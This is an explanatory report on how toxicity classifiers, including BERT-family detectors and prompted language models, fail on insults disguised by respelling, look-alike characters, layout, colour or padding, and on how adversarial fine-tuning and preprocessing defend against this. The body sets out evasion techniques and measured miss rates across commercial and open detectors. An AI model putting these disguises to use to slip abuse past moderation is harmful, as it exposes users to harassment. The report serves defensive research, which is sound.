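# Defending text toxicity classifiers against disguised spelling, layout and styling

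## What does a toxicity classifier read, and what does a person see?

A toxicity classifier, or detector, is a program that takes a piece of text and returns either a number for how toxic it is or a label, toxic or non-toxic. News sites, social networks and online games run these programs on their users' messages because no team of moderators could read them all. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has for years offered publishers a free classifier named Perspective. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. This definition depends on how a comment affects the person reading it, but the program receives only a string of characters and has no access to the reader or their screen.

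The difference between what a classifier reads and what a person sees hardly matters for most messages. It matters when a user tries to get an insult past the filter by changing the message's spelling, encoding, layout or colour. A person can still read the message, but the string may no longer resemble anything in the classifier's training data. A platform can respond by training the classifier further on disguised samples, instructing a general-purpose language model to disregard the disguise, or adding rules that undo it. Judging these options requires knowing how a message is processed from the time it is typed until it is classified.

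### From a post to a verdict

The platform decides what to do with each post by comparing its score to one or more thresholds. Suppose it sets thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It removes a post that scores 0.95 immediately, holds one that scores 0.7 for a human moderator, and publishes one that scores 0.2. If the platform lowers the thresholds, it catches more toxic posts but also more harmless ones.

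Besides removing comments, publishers use Perspective API's scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators with their review and let readers filter what they see. They can request separate scores for insults, threats, profanity or attacks on someone's identity. The game platform Roblox used to replace banned words in chat with hash marks, but in 2026 it began to rewrite the messages instead. In Dataconomy's example, "Hurry TF up!" becomes "Hurry up!", and everyone in the chat gets a notice of the change. Roblox also upgraded its filter at the same time to detect leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

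Thresholds also need rechecking, because a cut-off that suited a classifier last year may not suit it now. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, cites evidence that Perspective's scores varied significantly between evaluation periods, enough to change the ranking of the language models being tested.

### One post through a BERT-family detector

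Much of the research on disguised toxicity concerns detectors built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on its relatives RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns text into lists of numbers (vectors) that other programs can use. According to *bert-base-uncased*, Microsoft's catalogue page for the most common English version, its makers trained it on raw text without human labels, by hiding 15% of the words and having the model predict them. To make a toxicity detector, engineers add a small output layer, called the classification head, and then fine-tune the model by training it further on comments that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic.

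The post "You are an idiot" can be disguised as "You are an id10t", a mild example from *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) of the kind of trick the paper studies. A computer stores text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The code points for "idiot" are 105, 100, 105, 111, 116, and those for "id10t" are 105, 100, 49, 48, 116. Three of the five numbers match, so at this stage a program that compared the words character by character could still detect the resemblance.

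BERT works on units from a fixed vocabulary rather than on characters, so a tokenizer first cuts the string into these units. The vocabulary has 30,522 entries by default in Hugging Face's version of the model. According to TensorFlow's guide to these tokenizers, common words get their own entries, while the tokenizer breaks unknown words into pieces or single characters. The tokenizer first splits the text at spaces and punctuation and, in the uncased models, also lowercases it and strips accents. Then the WordPiece algorithm cuts up each word.

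WordPiece splits words greedily. It finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, cuts there, and repeats the process on the rest, writing "##" before any piece that continues a word. Cerebras' tokenizer source code gives the example of "unaffable", which becomes "un", "##aff", "##able". The documentation of PaddleNLP, a language-processing library, shows how bert-base-uncased splits "He was a puppeteer" into "he", "was", "a", "puppet", "##eer". The model receives only the pieces' positions in the vocabulary, here 2002, 2001, 1037, 13997 and 11510, between a start marker (101) and an end marker (102).

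"Idiot" is common enough to have its own entry in that vocabulary, so it should pass through whole. With "id10t" the tokenizer looks for the full string, fails, and drops characters from the end until it reaches "id", which is an ordinary abbreviation. From the remainder it should take "##10" and then "##t". The expected result is this:

| Word | Code points | Pieces under bert-base-uncased |
|---|---|---|
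| idiot | 105, 100, 105, 111, 116 | idiot |
| id10t | 105, 100, 49, 48, 116 | id, ##10, ##t |

A different model in the family has a different vocabulary and may cut elsewhere. But the exact cuts are not important to the argument. If you glue the pieces back together you get the word they came from, so two words with different letters can never produce the same sequence of pieces, whatever the vocabulary. (The one exception is a word that the tokenizer gives up on, which comes up below.)

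Each vocabulary number then selects one row from a large table. In the base version of BERT, a row is 768 numbers learned in training. The model learned the row for "idiot" from all the sentences that contained the word, and fine-tuning adjusted it further on comments that people had labelled as insults. It learned the rows for "id", "##10" and "##t" from text about identity cards, from numbers, and from words split so that a t was left at the end. The table contains no information about the shapes of characters, so it doesn't record that a 1 looks like an i or that a 0 looks like an o.

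This does not mean that the detector must miss the insult. The encoder passes the rows through a stack of layers, and in each layer the vector for one piece takes in information from all the others. "You are an" is already a hint. Given enough examples, the network can also learn that these three pieces in a row amount to an insult. At the end the head takes a single vector *h*, usually the one at the start marker, and computes

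score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *w* and *b* are weights from fine-tuning. The formula squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and that is the score the platform compares with its threshold. Whether "id10t" lands above or below it depends on what was in the training data. Kang and colleagues write that most existing detection methods suit ordinary text, and how much that costs them on disguised text is something one has to measure.

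### The same job by prompt

A general language model can also moderate posts without being trained specifically on toxicity. The operator writes a prompt containing the policy in plain language and the post, then asks the model to judge the post. The prompt often includes a few labelled examples as well; Kath and colleagues mention three to five. The model's weights don't change, so a new policy takes effect as soon as the operator edits the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned detector needs new labelled data and another round of training.

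These models also have tokenizers, so they receive vocabulary numbers rather than letter shapes. Their advantage is that they were trained on much more text, which presumably includes people writing "id10t" and others explaining it.

The drawback of language models is that they cost more to run, because they generate an answer one token after another, whereas a BERT-type classifier processes the whole input in parallel. According to Kath and colleagues, a query to a frontier model costs orders of magnitude more than a query to a small distilled one. They also report that language models used as moderators tend to flag harmless posts on sensitive subjects such as historical violence or medicine, and that they can label the same implicitly abusive sentence harmful or neutral depending on how the prompt is worded. Some models combine features of both approaches. Meta's Llama Guard, for example,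 is a language model fine-tuned for moderation that still accepts a policy in the prompt.

So platforms use both. Kath and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which small, fast models handle most of the traffic and language models handle the grey areas, such as sarcasm or complicated harassment. For the hardest cases, a language model summarises the evidence for a human, who decides. The survey draws on published research and industry practice but does not count platforms, so "typical" deserves some caution. Traffic volume is another reason to expect this arrangement, since Perspective alone was handling 500 million requests a day when Jigsaw (2021) last announced a figure. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and says that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Ready-made moderation continues elsewhere,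 for instance in PlayFab Party, a chat service for games that filters live text through Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

Under this division of labour, if the small model gives a disguised insult a middling score, the post goes to the language model and perhaps to a person. But if the small model scores it at 0.05, the post is published without the language model checking it. The small model's ability to detect disguised insults therefore matters even on a platform that also pays for a much better model.

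### Where the disguise sits

A disguise is only useful if the target can still read the text. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) measures this by asking people which of two altered versions of the same word, if either, is more legible, and trains models to predict their answers. Human reading is hard to match because people read text visually and can still make out a word that has lost much of its spelling.

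*Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (2024) cites a review by Villate-Castillo and colleagues that groups tricks into visual, phonetic, misspelling and negation. Negation changes what the sentence says, so this report does not count it as a disguise. For a defender, it is more useful to sort disguises by what they change and whether that change is in the plain string.

Misspelling and letter substitution include "id10t", repeated letters as in "iiiddioot", and spellings that only sound like the original word. The characters are all ordinary, and the string still contains everything a person uses to recognise the word, but the detector receives the word in unfamiliar pieces.

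Encoding disguises also change the string, but a person doesn't notice. Unicode covers the world's scripts, and some letters from different alphabets look the same. A Cyrillic "о" and a Latin "o", for example, are different code points. Other characters take up no space on the screen. The reader sees a normal word, but the tokenizer gets one that is not in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has the foreign letter, the tokenizer splits the word into pieces. If it doesn't, WordPiece replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" marker, so one odd character can erase the other letters too. The boundaries of this family are not firm. Kang and colleagues count "id10t" as a look-alike substitution, although a person can easily tell a 1 from an i.

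What a toxicity classifier reads depends heavily on its preprocessing settings. In the BERT tokenizer that TensorFlow distributes, Unicode normalisation (mapping variant forms of a character to one standard form) and lowercasing are both off by default. Engineers have to turn them on, and there are many other preprocessing rules besides these two.

Users can also disguise a word through layout, by writing it down the page, one letter per line, or by drawing large letters out of punctuation marks, which is known as ASCII art. The string contains all the characters, spaces and line breaks, but reading it from left to right may not reveal the word, which appears only when a screen displays the lines under each other. BERT's tokenizer discards this arrangement. The version in LiBai, another open-source library, splits the text at whitespace and keeps only what lies between, so it treats one space,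 ten spaces and a line break the same way. For ASCII art, the encoder therefore receives punctuation marks without the spacing that arranged them into letters.

Then there is styling: colour, highlighting, bold, size. This information usually sits outside the text, in HTML tags or in a separate formatting record, and what the classifier gets depends on how the platform extracts the text. If it passes on the raw source, the tags arrive as extra tokens of a sort the detector has rarely met. If it strips the markup first, the styling is gone. Imagine a harmless sentence in which a few letters are red, and the red letters spell an insult. After stripping, that post and the same sentence in plain black are the identical string, and a fixed classifier that receives only the string has to give them the same score. No amount of training can separate them, because the difference never reaches the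 model. The remedy, if there is one, has to come earlier, in what the platform feeds to the classifier. (The "bold" and "cursive" letters that people paste into their profiles are a different matter. Those are separate Unicode characters, so they belong with the encoding disguises and do survive in the string.)

Dilution leaves the toxic words unchanged and adds harmless text around or between them. The classifier receives all of this text. A person skims past the padding and finds the insult, but the classifier's head works from one vector for the whole input, and every added word has some influence on that vector. Length is a separate problem because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including markers. The platform has to cut anything longer or score it in sections, and the model doesn't receive the words that are cut.

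### Counting the misses

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 undisguised posts, 50 of them toxic (the figures are invented). It flags 40 of the 50, so its detection rate, the share of toxic texts it flags, is 80%. Machine-learning papers usually call this recall. The detector also flags 19 of the 950 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of 2%. It classifies 40 toxic and 931 harmless posts correctly, so its accuracy on undisguised text is 97.1%.

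That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 95% on the same posts. Of the 59 posts that the detector flagged, 19 are harmless, almost one in three. This happens even with a false-positive rate of only 2%, because harmless posts are so much more common than toxic ones. Many papers therefore report an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The invented detector has an F1 of 0.73. Kath and colleagues cite scores above 0.75 on standard benchmarks for GPT-4, by now an old model, when prompted without examples.

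Now suppose the people who wrote the 50 toxic posts disguise them, and the detector flags only 20. Its detection rate on disguised text is 40%, half of what it was. Its accuracy on undisguised text is still 97.1% because those posts haven't changed, so accuracy on ordinary comments doesn't show how well a detector handles disguises. A high detection rate isn't enough either, because a detector that flagged every oddly spelled message would catch all the misspelled insults but also flag harmless messages that use spellings like "gr8".

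## How far do detectors fall on disguised text, and why?

Kang and colleagues tested nine existing detectors on nine kinds of disguise. They built their test set, DynEscape, from a large public collection of English comments released by Jigsaw. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones in the collection by almost ten to one, so the researchers drew 20,000 of each and had a program disguise them. Five of the disguises change characters inside words by adding, dropping, repeating, swapping or substituting them, as in "id10t". Two act on whole words, either covering part of the word with symbols or replacing it with an abbreviation. The last two leave the comment unchanged and put harmless text in front of it. Each disguise has its own test set of 1,294 comments.

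About half of these comments are harmless, so a program that never flags anything scores about 50%, the same as random guessing.

Kang and colleagues report each detector's average accuracy over the nine disguises and its relative drop, meaning the loss as a share of its accuracy on ordinary text. The ordinary-text column below is calculated from those two figures.

| Detector | Ordinary text | Disguised text | Relative drop |
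|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 87% | 64.7% | 25.9% |
| Detoxify, multilingual | 87% | 63.9% | 26.6% |
| Detoxify, original | 89% | 62.8% | 29.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84% | 62.5% | 25.2% |
| ToxBERT | 72% | 61.7% | 14.4% |
| DeTox | 82% | 58.5% | 28.3% |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 86% | 57.9% | 32.5% |
| Paradetox | 87% | 55.8% | 35.8% |
| ToxRoBERTa | 83% | 54.7% | 34.0% |

Perspective and OpenAI Moderation are commercial services, and the other seven are fine-tuned detectors that anyone can download. ToxBERT has by far the smallest drop, mostly because it was already the weakest of the nine on ordinary text. On disguised text, it still does worse than four of the others.

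The relative drops also understate the damage, because guessing already scores 50%. Perspective scored 37 points above guessing on ordinary text but only 15 points above it on disguised text, losing about 60% of its advantage. ToxRoBERTa fell from 33 points above guessing to fewer than five.

### Different detectors, different weak points

Scores can differ widely between disguises, which the averages don't show. OpenAI Moderation scored 84.5% and 81.1% on the two disguises that add harmless text, close to its score on ordinary comments, but only 50.8% on letter substitution. With 1,294 comments, the sampling error is nearly three points either way, so 50.8% is indistinguishable from guessing. Perspective scored between 64% and 67% on all three disguises.

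Scores can also differ between detectors from the same project. On letter substitution, the original version of Detoxify scored 57.0% and the multilingual version scored 82.5%. The multilingual version uses XLM-RoBERTa, whose tokenizer converts many variant characters to their standard form before it splits the text into tokens. That may explain the gap, but Kang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

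A detector's good result on one disguise is weak evidence that it will handle another. OpenAI's classifier would have seemed robust if OpenAI had tested it only against added text. Similarly, when Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on one disguise, it usually did poorly on the others.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a detector failed. The researchers disguised the harmless comments in the same way as the toxic ones, so that a detector couldn't score well by flagging everything that looked odd. A score of 50.8% therefore has at least two possible explanations. The detector may be passing nearly all the disguised toxic comments or flagging nearly all the disguised harmless ones. The difference matters to a platform because the first failure lets abuse through and the second blocks ordinary users.

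### How hard is the test?

DynEscape is harder than a random sample of disguised comments would be. Kang and colleagues tested their disguised samples on detectors, including a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3, and kept the ones that evaded detection. They also used Perspective's own scores to help choose which words to alter, which probably put Perspective at a disadvantage. They describe the disguises as extreme compared with the ones people write themselves. The drops in the table are therefore better evidence that detectors can fail badly than of how often they fail in ordinary use.

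The researchers checked 450 of the disguised comments by hand, 50 for each disguise, and found that all of them fitted the definition of their disguise. This does not show that people can read the comments, because a word with a missing letter fits the definition even if nobody can recognise it. If some of the insults are unreadable, missing them does no harm.

Perspective's row will soon be impossible to check, because nobody will be able to rerun DynEscape on the service from January 2027. It is still running as of October 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access after February and is offering no help to users who must migrate. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a problem of measurement infrastructure, since researchers had used Perspective as a measuring instrument as well as a filter.

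### What gets through on Roblox

A test set made by a program can't show whether real users disguise their text, but on Roblox, at least, they do. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) collected about two million chat messages from four popular games in 2024 and 2025. Roblox offers no way to download chat, so they recorded 336 hours of the chat window on video and converted the images to text. This captured the messages as players saw them, after filtering. The filter had replaced text with hash marks in 88,273 messages, about 4% of the total.

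To find unsafe messages, Kaushik and Hasan split the chat into blocks of 50 messages and used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to flag suspicious ones. They read 440 of the flagged blocks and judged 322 to be unsafe. The model had found only 71% of the unsafe conversations in a human-labelled sample, so they regard their results as a lower bound. Much of what got through wasn't disguised. Grooming, for example, often consisted of ordinary questions that became alarming only when read together.

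The evidence on disguises comes from a second, smaller part of the study, which examined what users did after the filter had repeatedly masked their messages. The team read 12,612 messages from and around 94 such users. These users often tried again. They respelled the blocked word, replaced letters with digits or symbols, switched to an abbreviation or code word, rephrased the sentence, or spread it over several messages. Some tried one variant after another until something got through. The hash marks helped them by showing immediately when an attempt had failed.

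This shows that people use several of DynEscape's disguises against a working filter and that some attempts succeed, but it doesn't give a detection rate. When the filter masks a message, the recording shows only hash marks, so the researchers couldn't count the disguised messages that the filter stopped. They also chose these 94 users because the filter had often masked their messages, and most players are presumably less persistent.

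Roblox has changed the filter since the recordings. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes the older system as a set of rules plus specialised models, trained from a larger one, that were good at finding listed words but bad at finding terms that keep changing. In March 2026 the company added very large models to handle messages that the specialised models classify with low confidence. Roblox reports from its own experiments that the filter now detects leetspeak better, but its only figure for missed messages is a claimed twentyfold reduction for shared personal information. The gain also depends on the specialised models having low confidence on the messages they would otherwise get wrong.

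Kaushik and Hasan suggest that fixed patterns and approximate string matching, with a regularly updated list of slang, might catch respelled words better than language models, and with less computing. That would leave the language models for harder cases such as grooming. The proposal is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

### An untested claim about defences

The strongest recent statement about which defences work comes from research on evading filters. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) report that thirteen widely used moderation systems missed almost all of a set of messages that most people still recognised as harmful. In an appendix to the full version, they explain what they think a defender would have to do.

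Yang and colleagues say that an effective defence currently needs white-box access, meaning access to the inside of the classifier and not just its answers. Engineers can adapt BERT-family detectors by fine-tuning them on disguised samples, but this takes careful design for the particular task. They consider instructions in a language model's prompt less promising, because the result depends on the wording and doesn't carry over well to other cases. In their view, the model needs built-in rules about the changes that disguises make, or built-in invariances, which means it gives the same output before and after a stated change, such as writing a 0 for an o. They add that existing moderation systems don't support such modifications and that minor engineering adjustments won't be enough.

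All of this may be right, but the full version contains no experiment that tests it. Yang and colleagues don't fine-tune a detector on disguised samples and measure the gain, compare defensive prompts, or build a classifier with the invariances they recommend. In the conference proceedings abstract, published in August 2026, they promise a discussion of practical defences but don't mention testing any. Their list of released materials includes the implementation, evaluation scripts, datasets and human-study documents, but no defence experiment.

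They did show that existing systems fail when nobody has prepared them for the disguise. That is a good reason to look for a defence, but it doesn't show which defence to choose, because a system that fails without a defensive prompt might do better with one.

The demand for white-box access also seems too strong. A platform that rents a closed classifier can still process a post before sending it. If a rule first turns "id10t" back into "idiot", the classifier receives the standard spelling and its weights don't need to change. It is unclear whether such rules can cover enough disguises without garbling ordinary messages, but a platform can work on that problem without access to the model's internals.

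### Four causes of a miss

The claim is also too simple, because detectors miss disguised text for at least four reasons, and a defence that addresses one may not help with another.

**Unfamiliar tokens.** The tokenizer splits a respelled word into pieces that the model learned in other contexts. Kang and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that existing detectors learned from ordinary text. OpenAI Moderation's scores fit this explanation, since it did well when the toxic words kept their spelling but no better than chance when look-alike characters replaced some of the letters. The evidence is indirect, because nobody varied the tokenizer alone.

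Here the string usually still contains enough to identify the word, so a defender has several options. Fine-tuning can teach the detector what the odd pieces mean, a rule can restore the usual spelling before the tokenizer runs, and a model that reads single characters avoids the odd pieces. A prompted language model may also recognise the word if its training data included similar spellings. Abbreviations such as "BTM" ("bite me"), an example in DynEscape, contain no misspelled word to repair. A detector that doesn't already recognise one needs a slang dictionary or training data that includes it.

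**Lost reading order.** When a user spells out a word through the layout of a post, the string may contain all the letters but not next to one another. DynEscape contains no disguises of this kind, so its results don't show how large the effect is. Fine-tuning BERT can't help when a word is readable only from the line breaks and spacing, because its tokenizer discards both. The defender has to recover the arrangement before tokenization, either with a rule that reads down the lines as well as across them or by classifying an image of the post as displayed.

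The split messages on Roblox are a related case. The fragments arrive in the right order, but a classifier that scores one message at a time never receives them together. Kaushik and Hasan recommend scoring a stretch of conversation instead. They concede that doing this continuously for millions of users could take an unsustainable amount of computing, and suggest reserving it for people whose messages the filter has already blocked many times.

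Yang and colleagues point out that some platforms may remove colour and other formatting before classification. This gives the classifier cleaner text, but it becomes a problem when the platform publishes the post with its colours intact, because readers then see cues that the classifier never received.

No training or prompt can then enable the classifier to detect an insult spelled out in red letters, so fine-tuning can help only where the cue reaches the model. One remedy is to pass on the formatting in a form the classifier has learned to use, or to give an image model the rendered page. The other is to strip the formatting from the published post as well. This guarantees that readers and the classifier get the same text and requires no machine learning, but all users lose coloured text because a few abused it.

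**Dilution.** Harmless padding hides an intact insult from some detectors better than from others. OpenAI Moderation's scores fell very little on DynEscape's two padded versions, while ToxRoBERTa scored 79.8% on one and 55.3% on the other. Both versions put the extra text before the comment, so these scores don't measure how well detectors handle harmless words mixed in among the toxic ones.

Engineers can fine-tune the detector on padded samples, or they can cut a post into short overlapping sections, score each one and act on the highest score. The second method stops a long harmless passage from outweighing a short insult, but it also gives the detector more chances to flag a harmless post. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless sections and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless posts that contain ten sections. The errors in one post are probably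 related, which would make the true figure lower, but the platform would still have to raise its threshold and miss some insults. Cutting also doesn't help much when the harmless words sit between the toxic ones, because every section then contains both.

A single post can have more than one of these causes, and then the order of the repairs matters. A spelling rule that looks for whole words cannot work until another step has put scattered letters back in a row, and neither step can use colour information that the platform has already discarded.

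## How is a detector fine-tuned on disguised text, and what does it gain?

Adversarial fine-tuning means training a detector further on disguised samples that keep their original labels. If "You are an idiot" is labelled toxic in the training data, "You are an id10t" is labelled toxic too. The detector keeps the same design and needs no more compute to run, because the platform only replaces its weights. The method can't help with a disguise that never reaches the model, such as colour that the platform has stripped out.

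Most of the work goes into the data.

### Preparing the samples

Engineers first choose which disguise families to train on, ideally the ones their own users write. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) chose leetspeak, typos, look-alike letters and changes to diacritics (the marks added to some Polish letters) for a Polish safety classifier.

A program then makes the disguised copies. It can apply random changes during training, as Górski and colleagues did, so that the model can receive a different version of a text on each pass. It can also search for changes that make an existing detector miss the text, as Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) did at Amazon in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. Searching produces harder samples but takes more computation, because the program has to query a detector dozens of times for each text.

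A search for edits that lower a comment's toxicity score also finds edits that make the comment itself less toxic. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" in a complaint about the people running Seattle. The sample keeps its toxic label, so training on it would push the detector towards treating "capable" as an insult.

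This could happen because the Amazon programs swapped words for supposed synonyms as well as changing characters. A synonym swap isn't a disguise as defined here, since it changes the words people read, but the results of both Amazon studies combine synonym swaps with character changes. Of the 936,742 raw samples in *TaeBench*, about 5% came from a method that changes only characters, 19% from methods that swap only words, and the rest from methods that can do either or both.

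Zhu and colleagues filtered all of these samples, first removing duplicates, ungrammatical sentences and unnatural-sounding text, and then keeping only those that two models both classified as toxic. That left 264,672 samples, or 28%. Human annotators checked 200 samples at each stage, and the share they judged toxic rose from 88.5% before filtering to 94.2% after it. With 200 samples per stage, the rise is only just larger than chance would explain.

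For disguised spelling, the important check is whether a person can still read the message. Grammar and naturalness are reasonable checks for synonym swaps but poor ones here, because a word like "id10t" is misspelled on purpose. In *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) checked their DynEscape test set by having three master's students rate how well 450 disguised comments kept their meaning. The average rating was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the students compared each comment before and after the change, and a disguised word is much easier to read when you have just seen the original. A stricter check would show people only the disguised version.

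Engineers also need to separate the training texts from the test texts before disguising any of them. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, applied the same kind of training to SMS spam filters, but made their disguised training samples from 10% of the spam in their test set. Their filter therefore trained on altered copies of messages it later had to classify, which may have inflated its results. Górski and colleagues compared exact texts and found that 899 of the 900 texts in one public benchmark were already in their training data, but this usual check for duplicates would miss disguised copies.

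### Disguising harmless text as well

If every training text with a digit inside a word is toxic, the easiest way for the network to reduce its errors is to treat the digit itself as a sign of toxicity. The detector would then flag "gr8" along with "id10t", and a test set of only disguised insults would not reveal the problem.

If only the toxic training texts are disguised, the detector can learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of toxicity. Disguising harmless texts in the same way, as in DynEscape, and keeping their harmless labels prevents this.

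To measure what happens otherwise, Zhu and colleagues trained two detectors, Detoxify and one based on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), on ordinary Jigsaw comments and various additions. Their test samples include toxic comments altered to escape detection and harmless comments altered until a detector flagged them. The first two columns below show the error rates on these samples, and the last shows the F1 score on ordinary comments.

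| Training data | Disguised toxic text missed | Disguised harmless text flagged | F1 on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DistilBERT:** ordinary text only | 75.0% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| plus unfiltered toxic samples | 16.6% | 76.3% | 79.2% |
| plus filtered toxic samples | 14.6% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| plus filtered toxic and a few harmless | 12.7% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| plus filtered toxic and harmless, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% | 82.0% |
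| **Detoxify:** ordinary text only | 54.3% | 1.6% | 84.0% |
| plus unfiltered toxic samples | 22.9% | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| plus filtered toxic samples | 23.3% | 23.0% | 82.8% |
| plus filtered toxic and a few harmless | 22.8% | 20.6% | 83.0% |
| plus filtered toxic and harmless, balanced | 22.9% | 4.0% | 82.4% |

Adding only toxic samples sharply reduced misses but raised the false positive rate by about 20 points for both detectors. Adding harmless samples to balance the toxic ones removed nearly all of that increase. Compared with training on the toxic samples alone, the balanced set gave DistilBERT slightly more misses and Detoxify slightly fewer.

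A program picked these harmless samples because they are easy to mistake for toxic ones, so the false-positive rates don't estimate how often detectors flag ordinary slang. Zhu and colleagues probably tested Detoxify on the benchmark's 126 disguised harmless comments from Twitter rather than its 1,575 from Jigsaw. The unrounded rates of 23.02% and 3.97% match 29 and 5 messages out of 126, but can't be fractions of 1,575. The direction of the change is still believable, since DistilBERT's rate moves the same way on the larger set.

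The researchers balanced the training data by repeating the harmless comments many times, because they had only about 1,500 of them and 197,734 disguised toxic comments from Jigsaw. The detector would probably learn more from a more varied set.

One argument against a perfectly balanced training set is that people have less reason to disguise harmless messages, so odd spelling on a real platform may be a sign of toxicity, and balancing removes that sign. How much of it to keep depends on how often the platform's users write oddly for innocent reasons, which differs between a newspaper's comment section and a teenagers' group chat.

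### Three training objectives

Training adjusts the detector's weights to reduce a number called the loss. This is usually *L* = −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gives to the correct label, so the loss is high when *p* is low. In what follows, *x* is the original comment, *y* is its label, *T*(*x*) is a disguised version of the comment, and *f* is the detector. There are three common ways to include *T*(*x*) in the loss.

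**Augmentation** adds up the losses on the two versions:

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ · *L*(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *y*)

The weight λ sets how much the disguised version counts towards the total loss. Suppose the detector gives "You are an idiot" a 0.9 probability of being toxic and "You are an id10t" only 0.2. The losses are 0.105 and 1.609, and with λ = 0.5 the total is 0.105 + 0.805 = 0.910. If a change to the detector's weights moves the two probabilities to 0.88 and 0.7, the losses become 0.128 and 0.357, and the total falls to 0.306. Training favours this change even though it makes the detector slightly worse on the ordinary spelling. With λ = 0, the same change would raise the total from 0.105 to 0.128, so training would not favour it. Fine-tuning on disguised text can therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary text, and λ controls how much of a reduction training allows.

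Engineers often leave λ out of the formula and set the balance by choosing how many disguised samples to include. Bespalov and colleagues train first on ordinary text, then add the disguised samples to it, shuffle everything, and train again.

**Worst-case training** takes only the version with the highest loss, from a set *S* of allowed changes that includes leaving the comment alone:

max over *T* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *y*)

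In the example, training reduces the loss for "id10t", which is 1.609. A third spelling with a probability of 0.6 would not affect training until its loss became the largest. This objective fits the problem because a user who keeps trying needs only one version that gets past the detector. But finding the maximum loss takes a lot of computation. If each of the five letters in "idiot" had three acceptable forms, that word alone would have 243 spellings, and the program would have to search them again each time the weights changed.

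The Amazon studies search for hard samples against one fixed version of a detector, then train on them by augmentation. This takes much less computation than repeating the search throughout training, but the samples become outdated because different disguises may fool the detector once its weights change.

**A consistency penalty** compares the detector's two outputs with each other:

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + μ · *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*T*(*x*)))

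Here *D* measures the difference between the outputs and μ sets its weight. If *D* is the squared difference, the example starts with a penalty of (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49, which falls to about 0.03 after the change. The penalty needs no label, so engineers can also apply it to the many posts that nobody has classified. But a detector that wrongly scores both spellings at 0.1 gets no penalty, so the formula still needs the ordinary loss on labelled text.

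Górski and colleagues use a related method called R-Drop. It runs the same text through the network twice, randomly switching off different parts each time, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. Removing it lowered F1 by 2 points on a benchmark of harmful requests. This supports consistency training in general, but R-Drop compares two passes over the same string, not an ordinary spelling with a disguised one.

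None of these studies trains the same toxicity detector with each of the three objectives and compares the results. Most of the evidence supports augmentation because most of the experiments use it, but one of the other objectives might do better.

### Resetting the threshold

Fine-tuning changes the detector's scores, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable. Engineers can set a new one on texts kept out of training, for example by choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under 2%. Those texts must include enough harmless ones to measure that rate reliably.

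Górski and colleagues show what happens when thresholds are tuned on a set with very few safe texts. Their classifier gives separate scores for five categories, including crime. They first fitted its thresholds to a benchmark in which 505 of the 520 texts were positive for crime and hardly any were safe. The best threshold for crime was 0.025, and with it the classifier flagged every safe text they tested. Refitting the same model on a mixed set brought the false-positive rate down to 5.5%, but average F1 across the categories fell from 0.70 to 0.50 on the original benchmark. The benchmark texts were harmful requests in normal spelling, but anyone who tunes a threshold only on disguised insults can make the same mistake.

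### What the detectors gained

Fine-tuning helps most when a detector is tested on the disguise it was trained on. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on each of DynEscape's nine disguises, using 2,584 comments for each. On new comments with the same disguise, these nine detectors averaged 85.0% accuracy, while Perspective, the best of the untuned detectors, averaged 64.7%. Fine-tuned BERT did almost as well on disguised comments as Perspective did on undisguised ones.

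A single BERT detector trained on all nine disguises did slightly better, with 86.4%. This is convenient because a platform doesn't know in advance which disguise a post will use. However, the comparison with Perspective probably exaggerates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the researchers had deliberately selected comments that existing detectors missed.

In *TaeBench*, training on the balanced data raised the detection rate on disguised toxic text from 25% to about 84% for DistilBERT and from 46% to 77% for Detoxify. The filtering that Zhu and colleagues recommend contributed little. With filtered and unfiltered training sets of equal size, filtering reduced DistilBERT's miss rate by two percentage points and slightly increased Detoxify's.

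These tests use fixed samples. For a harder test, Bespalov and colleagues reran their search program on the retrained detector to look for new weaknesses. The table gives the program's success rate, which is the share of correctly flagged toxic texts that it could alter until the detector no longer flagged them.

| Detector | Success before | Success after | Ordinary F1 before | Ordinary F1 after |
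|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, toxic or not | 99.3% | 60.3% | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | 98.8% | 71.7% | 0.587 | 0.594 |
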